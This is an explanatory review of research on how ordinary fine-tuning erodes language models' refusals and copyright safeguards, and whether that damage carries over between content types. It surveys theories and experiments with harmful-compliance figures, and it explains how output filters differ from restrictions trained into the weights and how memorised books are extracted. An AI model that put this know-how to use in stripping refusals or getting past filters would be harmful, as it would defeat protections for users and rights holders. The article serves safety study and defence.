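# How fine-tuning weakens refusals and copyright safeguards, and how far the damage spreads between kinds of content

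## Fine-tuning, refusals and memorised text

Companies that offer large language models as assistants restrict what the assistants produce. An assistant should refuse to help with a serious crime, for instance, and should not reproduce long passages of the copyrighted books in its training data. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of new examples, can weaken either restriction, even if the examples contain nothing objectionable. Researchers have mostly studied the two restrictions in separate experiments, so it is hard to say whether damage to one implies damage to the other.

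### From pretraining to fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network that stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that set how strongly its units influence one another. It takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run a very large corpus through the network and adjust the weights to make the token that actually comes next more probable. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives the example of a model that has seen many fairy tales, which will probably continue "once upon a" with "time". The resulting base model continues almost any text plausibly, but it has not been trained to decline requests.

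Developers then turn the base model into an assistant. They train it on instructions paired with good answers and reward it for answers that people rate highly. This training also teaches the model to refuse requests that the developers want it to turn down. An aligned model is one that has had this training and that no customer has yet altered.

Fine-tuning, as the word is used here, comes after that. (Engineers often apply it to assistant training as well, since the mathematics is much the same.) Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the usual procedure as a search for a change Δθ to the aligned model's weights θ:

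$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

Each of the m examples contains a user's message u, a desired answer a, and some background instructions s. The training makes the desired answers more probable. The sum covers only the new examples, so unless they include refusals, no term rewards the model for keeping the refusals it learned earlier, and whether it keeps them is a side effect of the training. LoRA, a popular variant that needs fewer computing resources, leaves θ fixed and trains small added matrices with the same objective. Benign fine-tuning means fine-tuning on data that contain nothing harmful and that nobody chose in order to weaken a safeguard.

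A company can fine-tune a model without having its weights. It uploads examples, the provider trains the model on its own machines, and the company gets access to the fine-tuned version. With an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for download, anyone with suitable hardware can do the training without going through a provider. People mostly fine-tune for ordinary reasons. Fine-tuning often gives better and more consistent results on a specialised task than long instructions do, and it saves the cost of processing those instructions with every request. Qi and colleagues imagine developers who fine-tune a model to make an educational chatbot for high school students, trust the original model's restrictions, and never check whether they still work.

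Some published results on OpenAI's models are becoming impossible to repeat as the company withdraws the models and fine-tuning service they relied on. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the OpenAI model in the 2023 experiments, were due to shut down on October 23, 2026. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from anyone after January 6, 2027. Fine-tuning continues elsewhere, often on models whose owners are not bound by any provider's rules. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service for fine-tuning open-weight models with up to a trillion weights. Its first users were AI researchers, and it now also serves businesses training models for financial judgment, hardware design and specialised coding.

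### Where a safeguard can sit

Assistant training builds refusals into a model's weights, while other safeguards operate outside the model. A system prompt is text that a service's operator places before every user's message, such as an instruction not to imitate living authors. An input filter checks a request before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the model's text before the user sees it, perhaps by comparing it with a database of copyrighted works. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, count all of these among the measures that AI companies take against infringing output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, make the distinction that matters most here, between safeguards in the model itself and those in the system around it.

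Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but not its filters. It also leaves the wording of the system prompt unchanged, but it can weaken the model's trained tendency to obey that prompt. Filters continue to act on a fine-tuned model as long as it runs on the provider's machines. Liu and colleagues attribute some of the lower scores of Google's fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro to output filters that were still in place. Someone who runs downloaded weights has no filter unless they install one.

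If a fine-tuned model on a provider's service still produces no copyrighted text, the restriction in its weights may have survived, or it may be gone and a filter may be blocking the output. Tests from outside the service can't distinguish these cases. If the restriction is gone, the model could produce copyrighted text when someone moves the same weights to a system without the filter.

### A bank robbery and a novel

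If a user asks an aligned model how to rob a bank and it declines, its response is easy to recognise as a refusal. The model could have composed an answer, since its pretraining covered banks, alarms, crime reports and thrillers, and it could have combined that general knowledge in words that appear in no source. Researchers measure refusals by putting many such requests to a model and reporting harmful compliance, the share that it answers. Qi and colleagues, for example, wrote 330 requests in 11 categories drawn from Meta's and OpenAI's published lists of forbidden uses. Each category is a content type, a class of restricted output, as are private data, novels and song lyrics.

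Now suppose the user asks for a chapter of a recent novel. The model does not supply it. It may refuse outright, or it may write a new scene that fits the plot, as Liu and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o did before fine-tuning. General knowledge is of little use here, because the chapter is one exact sequence of words. The probability that a model generates a given sequence y of ℓ tokens after a prompt p is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on those before it:

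$$q(y \mid p)=\prod_{t=1}^{\ell} q(y_t \mid p,\, y_{<t})$$

A model that gave each correct token a 50% probability, which would be very good guessing for literary prose, would produce a particular 50-token passage less than once in a quadrillion attempts. At 99% per token, it would succeed about 60% of the time. If a model assigns probabilities that high throughout a passage that isn't formulaic, its weights contain information specific to that passage.

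The two safeguards therefore fail under different conditions. Once a model has lost its refusals, it can answer the bank question, but even with every restriction on copying removed, it can't reproduce a chapter it never memorised.

Memorisation is the encoding of a specific training text in a model's weights, so that the text can be generated from them. Recitation is output that reproduces memorised text word for word or nearly so; Cooper and Grimmelmann call it regurgitation. A new chapter in a novelist's style is neither, however close the imitation. Extraction means getting a model to recite a passage too long to be matched by chance. The field's standard minimum is 50 tokens, roughly 37 words, according to Cooper (2026) in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*.

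The length of a reproduced passage does not by itself prove memorisation. A chatbot will repeat a novel's first sentence if the user types the sentence and asks for it back, which is no evidence that the sentence is in the weights. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, give a less obvious example, a published extraction method that searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence. They found that it worked on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model they tested was trained. The model could not have memorised Brunson's remark, so success with this method does not prove memorisation. Researchers can address this with a negative control, running the same measurement on comparable text from outside the training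 data to see how often it gives a false positive.

A successful extraction that passes such a check is strong evidence that the text is inside the model, an inference that *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) treats as uncontroversial in machine learning. A failed extraction is much weaker evidence that the text is absent. The model may never have stored the chapter, it may have stored the chapter but been trained not to recite it, or the researcher may have used the wrong prompt. Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models. Two continued a novel's opening on request, and the other two refused at first, although their weights contained text from the same book.

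Suppression stops a model from outputting material it holds, while removal takes the material out of the weights. An output filter that blocks a memorised novel is suppression, and so is training the model to decline requests for it. The surest form of removal is to delete the novel from the training data and train a new model from scratch, which is usually too expensive. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge or text from an existing model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) points out that most unlearning methods for generative models aim at suppression instead.

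Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues also observe that removal works on discrete pieces of training data but has no clear target when the unwanted thing is a general ability. A developer could in principle remove a novel, which is a discrete piece of data. The knowledge needed to plan a robbery is spread over countless harmless texts, and a model without it would lack much other knowledge too, so suppression is realistically the only safeguard available for the bank question.

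### Three meanings of "does not transfer"

A company that has fine-tuned a model may say that any damage to one safeguard does not transfer to others. This claim can mean at least three things, each of which needs different evidence.

Carry-over is the spread of a safeguard's weakening from one type of content to another. Without it, a fine-tuned model could answer questions it used to refuse but still not recite novels. Testing for carry-over requires measuring both safeguards before and after the same fine-tuning. Any novel used in the test must also be one the model is known to have memorised. Otherwise, the model's failure to recite it is not evidence that the copyright safeguard still works.

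A model's refusals on one type of content may not predict its behaviour on another. If a fine-tuned model still refuses the bank question, for example, that may not show whether it will withhold the text of novels or song lyrics. This can be true even when damage spreads between types of content. Suppose refusals about violent crime are sturdy and the restriction on lyrics is fragile. Heavy fine-tuning breaks both, but light fine-tuning breaks only the restriction on lyrics, so a tester who then asks only about violent crime sees a perfect score.

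Fine-tuning on one kind of data can also fail to unlock another kind of content. Liu and colleagues report that training on Haruki Murakami's novels led models to reproduce text from books by unrelated authors, while training on machine-written stories brought out far less. Cooper disputes that the machine-written stories had so little effect, and objects that practice on real literary prose may simply make a model better at producing book-like wording. Even an undisputed result of this kind would show only that one dataset is poor at unlocking one kind of content, and the next customer may use a different dataset.

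The phrase is risky because readers can easily take evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another. A finding that a model fine-tuned on machine-written stories reproduces memorised text from few novels doesn't show that a model fine-tuned on real novels would do the same, or how either kind of training affects refusals.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theories of fine-tuning suggest why training on a few examples might undo the effects of training on many, and some predict which safeguards should be fragile. They cannot establish that a particular model has changed, which takes behavioural experiments that compare how often it complies with harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. A clear rise shows that refusals have weakened but doesn't identify the cause. The model might no longer detect that a request is harmful, or it might detect this and answer anyway.

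Measuring the model's internal states helps to separate those possibilities. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as harmfulness, from these states. A refusal direction is a direction in the states along which refused and answered requests differ. If a probe can still identify harmful requests after the model stops refusing them, the information is still present and something later in the process has changed, but the probe alone can't show that the model uses the information.

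The main evidence for copyrighted text is extraction, and its strength depends on how extraction is measured. Liu and colleagues rely heavily on book memorization coverage (bmc@5), the share of a book's words that fall in matches of five or more words with any of a model's outputs. Cooper argues that five words are far too few to rule out coincidence, particularly when the prompt summarises the passage, and that the experiment lacked a negative control that could have shown how much this matters. Cooper does accept the longest unbroken passages, which run to hundreds of words, as real recitation. Those passages can support a conclusion about storage that the coverage figures alone cannot.

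Relearning tests check whether unlearning removed material from a model or only suppressed it. A researcher briefly trains the model after unlearning and checks whether the material returns. If the model produces text that the brief training did not contain and could not have taught, that text was still stored in the weights. Failure to recover any text does not prove removal, because a different or longer training run might still succeed.

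Only studies that test more than one kind of content on the same fine-tuned model can show directly whether damage to one safeguard carries over to another. Separate experiments on refusals and on novels, with different models and training data, can both be sound and still not show how the two safeguards are related.

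## Theories of why a little training undoes a lot

When the new examples include no refusals, nothing in the fine-tuning objective rewards a model for continuing to refuse, but that alone is no reason for the training to do harm. Suppose the examples are m homework questions x_i with good answers a_i, and the aligned model would meet a request for help with a bank robbery, h, with a refusal, r. One small training step of size η changes the refusal's log-probability by approximately

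$$\Delta\log p(r\mid h)\;\approx\;\eta\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_\theta\log p(a_i\mid x_i)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log p(r\mid h)$$

Each gradient ∇ is the direction in which to move the weights to make that text more probable as fast as possible. The product of the gradients for a homework answer and a refusal is positive if a change that makes the answer more probable also makes the refusal more probable, and negative if it makes the refusal less probable. Real networks use many of the same weights for homework and refusals. If they used separate weights, every product would be zero, and no amount of training on homework would weaken the refusals. A theory of fragile safeguards has to explain why training on harmless data so often makes refusals less probable, and why so little of that data is enough to weaken them.

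### How far a small shift can go

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose a model can begin its reply to the bank question only with a refusal or an answer, and the probability of a refusal is 0.98. The log-odds of refusing are then ln(0.98/0.02), or about 3.9. If fine-tuning lowers them by 4.5, to about −0.6, the probability of a refusal drops to about 0.35. A model that always takes the likelier opening would go from refusing every time to answering every time.

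The same shift would barely affect a stronger refusal. A refusal with a probability of 0.9999 has log-odds of about 9.2, and after losing 4.5 it still has a probability of 0.99. If both models always choose the more likely opening, both get perfect scores before fine-tuning, so a perfect score is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning a refusal can withstand.

The damage can also look sudden when fine-tuning changes the log-odds of refusal at a steady rate. For each unit of log-odds, a probability p moves by roughly p(1−p), which is 0.02 when p is 0.98 and 0.25 when p is 0.5. If a model starts out refusing almost every time, the early part of that change therefore hardly affects its behaviour.

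To recite a chapter of a novel, a model must assign a high probability to every token, so shifting its probabilities at one point could not teach it the chapter. But if the model has already memorized the chapter and only the opening of its reply prevents recitation, such a shift could be enough to make it recite the text.

### Refusals that depend on their first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that a model's safety depends almost entirely on how its reply opens. They gave the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 experiments to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an aligned open-weight model from Meta, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base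 model had already learned from ordinary text that such an opening seldom leads to the help requested. Assistant training can therefore make a model look safe by teaching it to open with a refusal, without changing much of what it would write after a different opening. The two versions' token probabilities along harmful answers differed most over the first few tokens, which fits this explanation.

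Fine-tuning seems to undo refusals by changing the same few tokens. The researchers trained the aligned model on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, and the gradients were largest at the start of each answer. The model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. If one treats these rates as probabilities, the log-odds of refusing fell by about 2.9 in the first two updates and 2.4 in the next two, although compliance rose much more in the second pair.

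Their best evidence comes from changing the training objective to keep the probabilities of the first five tokens close to the aligned model's while barely constraining later tokens. Harmful fine-tuning then raised compliance to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under the usual objective. Fine-tuning on harmless conversation summaries raised it to 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and the model learned to summarise almost as well as it did with the usual objective.

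*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives why assistant training mainly affects the opening of a response. A model tends to continue consistently with what it has already written. Once a refusal has begun, its later tokens are already probable and produce only small gradients, so most of the learning happens at the start. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) extends the claim to all the common methods of assistant training. Developers may still have some control over how far into a response the training reaches. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged training order made the suppression of unsafe text 2.7 times as strong between tokens 20 and 100.

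Shallow refusals are only part of the problem. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained a version of Llama on 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. When they began its replies with five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 2.8% of the time, against 42.1% for the original. It also kept more of its refusals after benign fine-tuning, but harmful fine-tuning still broke it. A stock opening also evidently isn't enough to make a model vulnerable to harmless data. Google's Gemma refused just as uniformly as Llama, with 96.7% of its refusals beginning "I am unable", yet the summarising data that raised Llama's rate of harmful answers to 23.4% left Gemma's at 2.0%, almost where it began.

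### A pull back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, trace the weakness to the amount of data behind each behaviour. They treat a model as a compressor, since a model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits. A model of limited size has to divide its capacity between the enormous pretraining corpus and the much smaller set of assistant examples. When a little new data disturbs the balance, their theorem has the fit to each earlier dataset change in inverse proportion to its size:

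$$|D_{\text{pre}}|\cdot\Delta_{\text{pre}}\;\approx\;|D_{\text{align}}|\cdot\Delta_{\text{align}}$$

Here |D| is the volume of a dataset and Δ is the change in how far the model's outputs diverge from that dataset. The researchers compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the softer spring further. If a model had 10,000 times as much pretraining data as assistant data, its fit to the assistant data would worsen about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. They call this property elasticity.

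To test it, they trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models that had seen more safe examples started out safer but deteriorated faster, then levelled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. It was also easier to train a model to imitate an earlier stage of itself than a later one. This held in all 27 comparisons, though in one the training losses were nearly equal, at 0.1719 and 0.1721.

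The theorem differs greatly from actual fine-tuning because it describes a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas companies normally fine-tune on only the new data. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which the researchers name as their main theoretical limitation. And their second-stage examples taught the opposite of the first stage, so almost any theory would predict some loss of safety.

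Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) tested the idea further in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. Models trained to misbehave returned to normal just as readily when trained on good answers, so the pull can also help a safeguard. Models that had learned to refuse with one fixed template lost their safety faster than models that had learned varied refusals, even when the later training data were Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions and answers. Among models whose safety training had worn off to the same level, those that had received more of it relearned it faster. The earlier training therefore still had an effect, which a simple return to the pretrained state would not explain.

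Two other results don't fit the theory well. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models extra refusal training with either 256 or about 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned them all on the same 100 harmless examples. If deeper alignment rebounds faster, the models with more refusal training should have ended up complying with more harmful requests. They complied with fewer, for both models and both datasets tested. In one case, the harmful compliance rate reached 59.6% with more refusal training and 85.7% with less.

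In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added documents about well-behaved AI systems to a model's pretraining text. The documents made up about 1% of the text and cut the rate at which the model chose the bad option in written scenarios from 45% to 9%. The model still behaved better than one pretrained without these documents after both had the same assistant training, which supports the idea that pretraining has a lasting effect. But a model pretrained on extra documents about badly behaved AI also behaved better after assistant training than one pretrained without them. If models were simply pulled towards their pretraining text, this one would have behaved worse.

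### A mistaken task instead of lost knowledge

A model that stops doing something may still be able to do it. On this account, a model implicitly works out what kind of task a prompt sets, and fine-tuning biases that inference. One can write the probability of a reply y to a prompt x as a sum over possible tasks T:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{T}p(T\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,T)$$

Fine-tuning on ordinary questions would make the model more likely to treat any prompt as an ordinary question, while leaving its skill at each task mostly unchanged. It would then answer the bank question because it treats the question as routine, although it still has the ability to refuse. The idea comes from work on implicit inference by Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan (2024). According to the summary in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), a different prompt can restore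 abilities that fine-tuning seemed to have removed. Since these abilities return without any training, they must have remained in the weights.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from controlled experiments in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025). They found that the first steps of training on a new task disrupted how a model applied its earlier knowledge, and that keeping the network's lowest layers fixed prevented much of the loss.

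Palit and colleagues show how a model can lose access to facts it still stores. They trained a network on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, until it could recall every fact, and then trained it only on biographies of new people. When the new answers overlapped with those of both old sets, recall of both declined slowly. When the new answers overlapped only with B's, recall of A collapsed before the network had learned the new facts. Recall of A then partly recovered before beginning a slow decline. Because A never reappeared in training, the facts must have survived the collapse.

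The collapse came from a shift shared by all the old facts. Questions about different people are similar, so training on the new answers moved the network's internal states for every question in the same direction, towards the answers that were now common. Subtracting this shift eliminated the collapse. Benign fine-tuning data are similarly lopsided, because they contain helpful answers but no refusals. Training on them could cause a shared shift towards answering, which would hide refusals without erasing anything.

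The analogy is limited because the biographies test recall of facts, while refusing is a choice about how to respond. Recall of A also recovered with longer training, but refusals don't clearly do so. In Guo and colleagues' main experiment, harmful compliance was 75.4% after 100 examples and 71.2% after 5,000. Nobody observes the inferred task directly, so the theory is easy to fit to a result after the fact.

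It does make one testable claim, that the underlying knowledge survives. Probes by Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, suggest that it largely does in chat models. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, found the opposite in guard models, which are classifiers that screen the inputs and outputs of other models. After benign fine-tuning, the guard model Granite Guardian went from refusing 85% of the time to never refusing, and its internal boundary between harmful and harmless requests collapsed. The researchers suspect that specialised classifiers are more brittle because they concentrate their safety knowledge in fewer places.

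### Sharp directions in the weights

The geometric accounts start from the fact that some changes to a model's weights matter far more than others. Guo and colleagues measure this for refusals with a Fisher matrix,

$$\hat F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^{\top},\qquad g_i=\nabla_\theta\log p(r_i\mid h_i)$$

which records how strongly the probability of each desired refusal r_i reacts to small changes in the weights. Its largest eigenvalue is the sharpness, the reaction in the most sensitive direction. Before any extra refusal training, a single direction accounted on average for 49% of the measured sensitivity of refusals, against 27% for answers to science questions. Refusals thus seem to depend on fewer directions than knowledge does.

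The researchers then fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples. In the last layer of the network, sharpness rose about elevenfold for refusals and hardly at all for science answers. They interpret this to mean that the model still detects harm but its final layers no longer use this information to refuse. Ten examples of refusals were enough to bring harmful compliance back to zero, and so few could hardly have taught the model from scratch which requests are harmful. Guo and colleagues also tested whether the damage came from a few examples whose gradients conflict with safety. Choosing the 100 examples that conflicted least reduced harmful compliance, but only to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for a random selection.

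Copying the aligned model's final-layer state into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the final layer is responsible. The output comes almost directly from that state, so copying it would restore the aligned model's choice wherever in the network the fault arose. Cao and colleagues found changes by the middle of the network in five of eight models.

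The rise in sharpness could instead be a symptom of the damage. In the two-way example above, the gradient of log p with respect to the log-odds is 1−p, which grows from 0.02 to 0.65 as the refusal's probability p falls from 0.98 to 0.35. The measured sharpness would therefore tend to rise whenever refusals became less probable, whatever the cause.

The training was also harsh enough to reduce the model's general performance. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% it would get by guessing. With LoRA, 100 examples did not weaken refusals, but 5,000 raised harmful compliance to 44.8%.

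Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, have a different geometric theory, which concerns the path that training takes. Each aligned skill has its own small set of sensitive directions, and fine-tuning on an unrelated task may at first move the weights at right angles to them. The path then bends, because the gradient changes as the weights change. If it bends towards the sensitive directions, the distance moved along them grows with at least the square of training time t. Damage grows with the square of that distance, and so with the fourth power of time:

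$$\text{distance}\propto t^2,\qquad \text{damage}\propto(\text{distance})^2\propto t^4$$

Doubling a short training run would then multiply the damage by about 16. This would explain why the first few steps can seem safe and why a defence that checks only the initial direction of training can fail.

The theorem assumes that the aligned model starts out ideal at every skill and that the path bends the wrong way. The experiments test whether damage is greater when the total change in the weights overlaps more with the sensitive directions. They don't test the bending or the fourth-power law. Greater overlap mostly did go with greater damage in full fine-tuning, but the relationship was unclear with LoRA.

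Other work casts doubt on how separate those directions are. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) cites evidence that the directions behind safety overlap substantially with those behind general usefulness. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites earlier studies in which freezing the weights that seemed most important for safety failed to preserve it.

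### What the theories predict about carry-over

Suppose two companies fine-tune copies of the same aligned model, one on general questions and answers and the other on passages from novels. A tester then asks each copy the bank question and requests a chapter that the original model had memorised.

If refusals depend on their opening words, both copies should be less likely to refuse either request. Refusals about robbery and about a novel begin with similar phrases. Neither dataset contains those phrases, so training on either could make them less probable for every subject. This prediction applies only if the model protects the novel by refusing. It doesn't apply if the model writes a new scene instead, as GPT-4o did, because that response has no stock opening.

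If fine-tuning pulls a model back towards its pretrained behaviour, the model should also fail on both requests. This theory covers the new scene too, because a base model given the start of a memorised chapter tends to continue it. The topic of the fine-tuning data should make little difference. The amount of training behind each safeguard should matter more. If the developer used far fewer examples about copyright than about crime, the copyright safeguard should fail first.

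Task inference suggests that fine-tuning weakens safeguards most for requests that resemble the training data. The copy trained on general questions should be more likely to answer the bank question, which looks like one of them. The copy trained on novels should be more likely to recite copyrighted text but keep most of its refusals about crime. Rewording a request could also change the result considerably, so a tester who used only one phrasing might miss the damage.

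The two geometric theories disagree about how damage spreads between subjects. Guo and colleagues propose that refusals share one route to the output. If so, refusals should weaken together across subjects, and retraining the model to refuse on one subject should help restore the others. In Springer and colleagues' theory, each skill can fail separately, depending on which sensitive directions the training affects. Unless someone measures those directions in advance, this theory is compatible with almost any pattern of carry-over.

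Testing the copy trained on novels is more useful. If it recites the chapter but still refuses to explain how to rob the bank, that would favour task inference or separate sensitive directions. If it does both, that would favour a shared opening, a shared route or a general pull towards pretraining.

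## Experiments on refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

In 2023, Qi and colleagues measured how often Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. For harmless training data, they used three public datasets that developers already used, and trained on each for a single pass. Alpaca and Dolly contain instructions and answers, while LLaVA-Instruct pairs instructions with images. GPT-4 then rated every reply to the 330 harmful requests from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the replies with the worst score.

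| Model | Training data | Harmful compliance before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ slightly because each collection had its own system prompt. Training on deliberately harmful examples did far more damage, raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate above 90%. The table is more relevant to ordinary customers, who have no reason to expect any damage.

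### Uneven damage across categories

Qi and colleagues wrote 30 requests for each of their 11 categories: illegal activity, child abuse content, hate and violence, malware, physical harm, economic harm, fraud and deception, adult content, political campaigning, privacy violation, and tailored financial advice. Judged by average scores on the 1-to-5 scale, benign fine-tuning weakened refusals more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for the other categories. This was true of both models and every benign dataset.

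The researchers guessed that the developers' safety training had covered some categories better than others, though they said the imbalance might instead be in the pretraining text. In either case, they suggested, developers could make a model more robust by giving the weak categories more attention before release.

With only 30 requests per category, a true rate of 32% would be measured with a standard error of about 8.5 percentage points, so the differences between categories in any single experiment could be noise. Noise is an unlikely explanation overall, because the differences recur across five combinations of model and data. But all five used the same 30 requests per category, so the weakness could be specific to those requests and not apply to malware or fraud in general. For example, one request under economic harm asks for a forum post advertising a "secret" betting strategy. This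 looks much like an ordinary writing task, and a model just fine-tuned on such tasks might answer it for that reason alone.

The companies' usage policies give some support to the guess about safety training. Meta's policy has no rule like OpenAI's on economic harm or political campaigning, so Meta had less reason to train Llama to refuse such requests. This difference doesn't explain the results for malware and fraud, which both companies prohibit.

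If fine-tuning lowered the log-odds of refusal equally in every category, the model would first stop refusing where its refusals were weakest. So uneven damage also doesn't mean that each category has a separate safeguard.

### Which harmless data weaken refusals

Alpaca and Dolly consist mostly of open-ended instructions with full replies. Many companies instead train on narrow tasks with checkable answers, such as multiple-choice questions. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I do (Safely)*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on seven datasets of such tasks. The fine-tuned model still refused every request in AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful instructions. They contrast this with the harmful response rates of 16.1% and 12.1% that Qi and colleagues found after fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, although those figures come from a different set of requests.

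When they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on PIQA, a collection of questions about everyday physical tasks, it complied with 0.2% of the harmful requests. When they trained it on the same material rewritten as instructions with full replies, it complied with 29.4%. The subject matter was the same, so the form of the examples must have made the difference.

Later work mostly finds the same split between datasets. In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, Heimann and Jacob (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and it still refused 97.8% of harmful prompts. When they used Alpaca with identical settings, it refused only 49.6%. In Cao and colleagues' 138 fine-tuned models, Alpaca weakened refusals in every LoRA run on the seven main models, while maths and medical-exam questions usually did not.

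Eiras and colleagues' conclusion that well-meaning users are unlikely to produce a harmful model by training on such tasks now looks too optimistic. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024), six passes over GSM8K raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 2.75% to 11% on a test set called DirectHarm4. The same fine-tuned model complied with only 0.26% of requests on AdvBench, so testing on AdvBench alone would have shown almost nothing wrong.

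Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, challenge the conclusion. They trained three models on seven tasks, including maths, medical questions, translation and programming, at two learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. The higher rate, ten times the lower, did much more damage in all three models on most tasks. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which complied with 65.5% of the DirectHarm4 requests before fine-tuning, deteriorated substantially even at the lower rate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers found little danger because they used more robust models and cautious settings. Developers have a reason to choose the higher rate, however, because it usually gave better results on the task itself.

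Experiments with the same model and dataset can give opposite results. Cao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept its refusals after LoRA training on GSM8K, whereas *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial damage from training the same model on the same dataset with LoRA. Task-style data are safer on average, but using them doesn't guarantee that a particular run is safe.

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested whether refusals weaken more when the fine-tuning data resemble the examples that taught the model to refuse. Companies rarely publish those examples, so the researchers trained a base version of Llama-2-7B to be an assistant themselves. Some copies received the 5,000 safety examples whose internal representations were most similar to those of the fine-tuning dataset, Alpaca. Others received the 5,000 least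 similar or a random 5,000. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, harmful compliance was 44.7% for the most similar, 39.7% for the least similar and 41.3% for the random selection. They argue that safety training on too narrow a range of examples weakens more easily when later data fall in the same range.

The effect is modest and less reliable with less safety data. With 1,000 examples, random selection did worst, at 56.3%, compared with 48.3% for the most similar examples and 45.3% for the least similar. The amount of safety training mattered more. A model that received all 7,700 or so examples ended at 32.3%.

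The same experiments show that the size of a fine-tuning dataset is a poor guide to the damage it does. Fine-tuning on a subset of 52,000 Alpaca examples took that best-protected model from 3.3% to 32.3%, while 100 Alpaca examples, all requests for lists, took it to 69.7%. None of those examples is harmful, so a filter for dangerous content should let them through.

### Steps, settings and the wording around a request

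In the runs by Cao and colleagues that ended with weaker refusals, harmful compliance typically rose by 22 percentage points over 200 steps, with 9 of those points coming in the first 25 steps. Full training weakened refusals more than LoRA did on the same instruction data. Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance ended between 53.5% and 84.4% with full training and between 34% and 59% with LoRA. However, the two methods used different learning rates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the method. Qi and colleagues found that larger learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more when models were fine-tuned on Alpaca.

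The text around each request can matter as much as any of these settings. Developers usually place a user's message inside a fixed template, which may include a system prompt. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat, after training on GSM8K with Alpaca's template, complied with 46.4% of the DirectHarm4 requests when tested with that template. The same weights complied with 1% when tested with a template containing Meta's recommended safety prompt.

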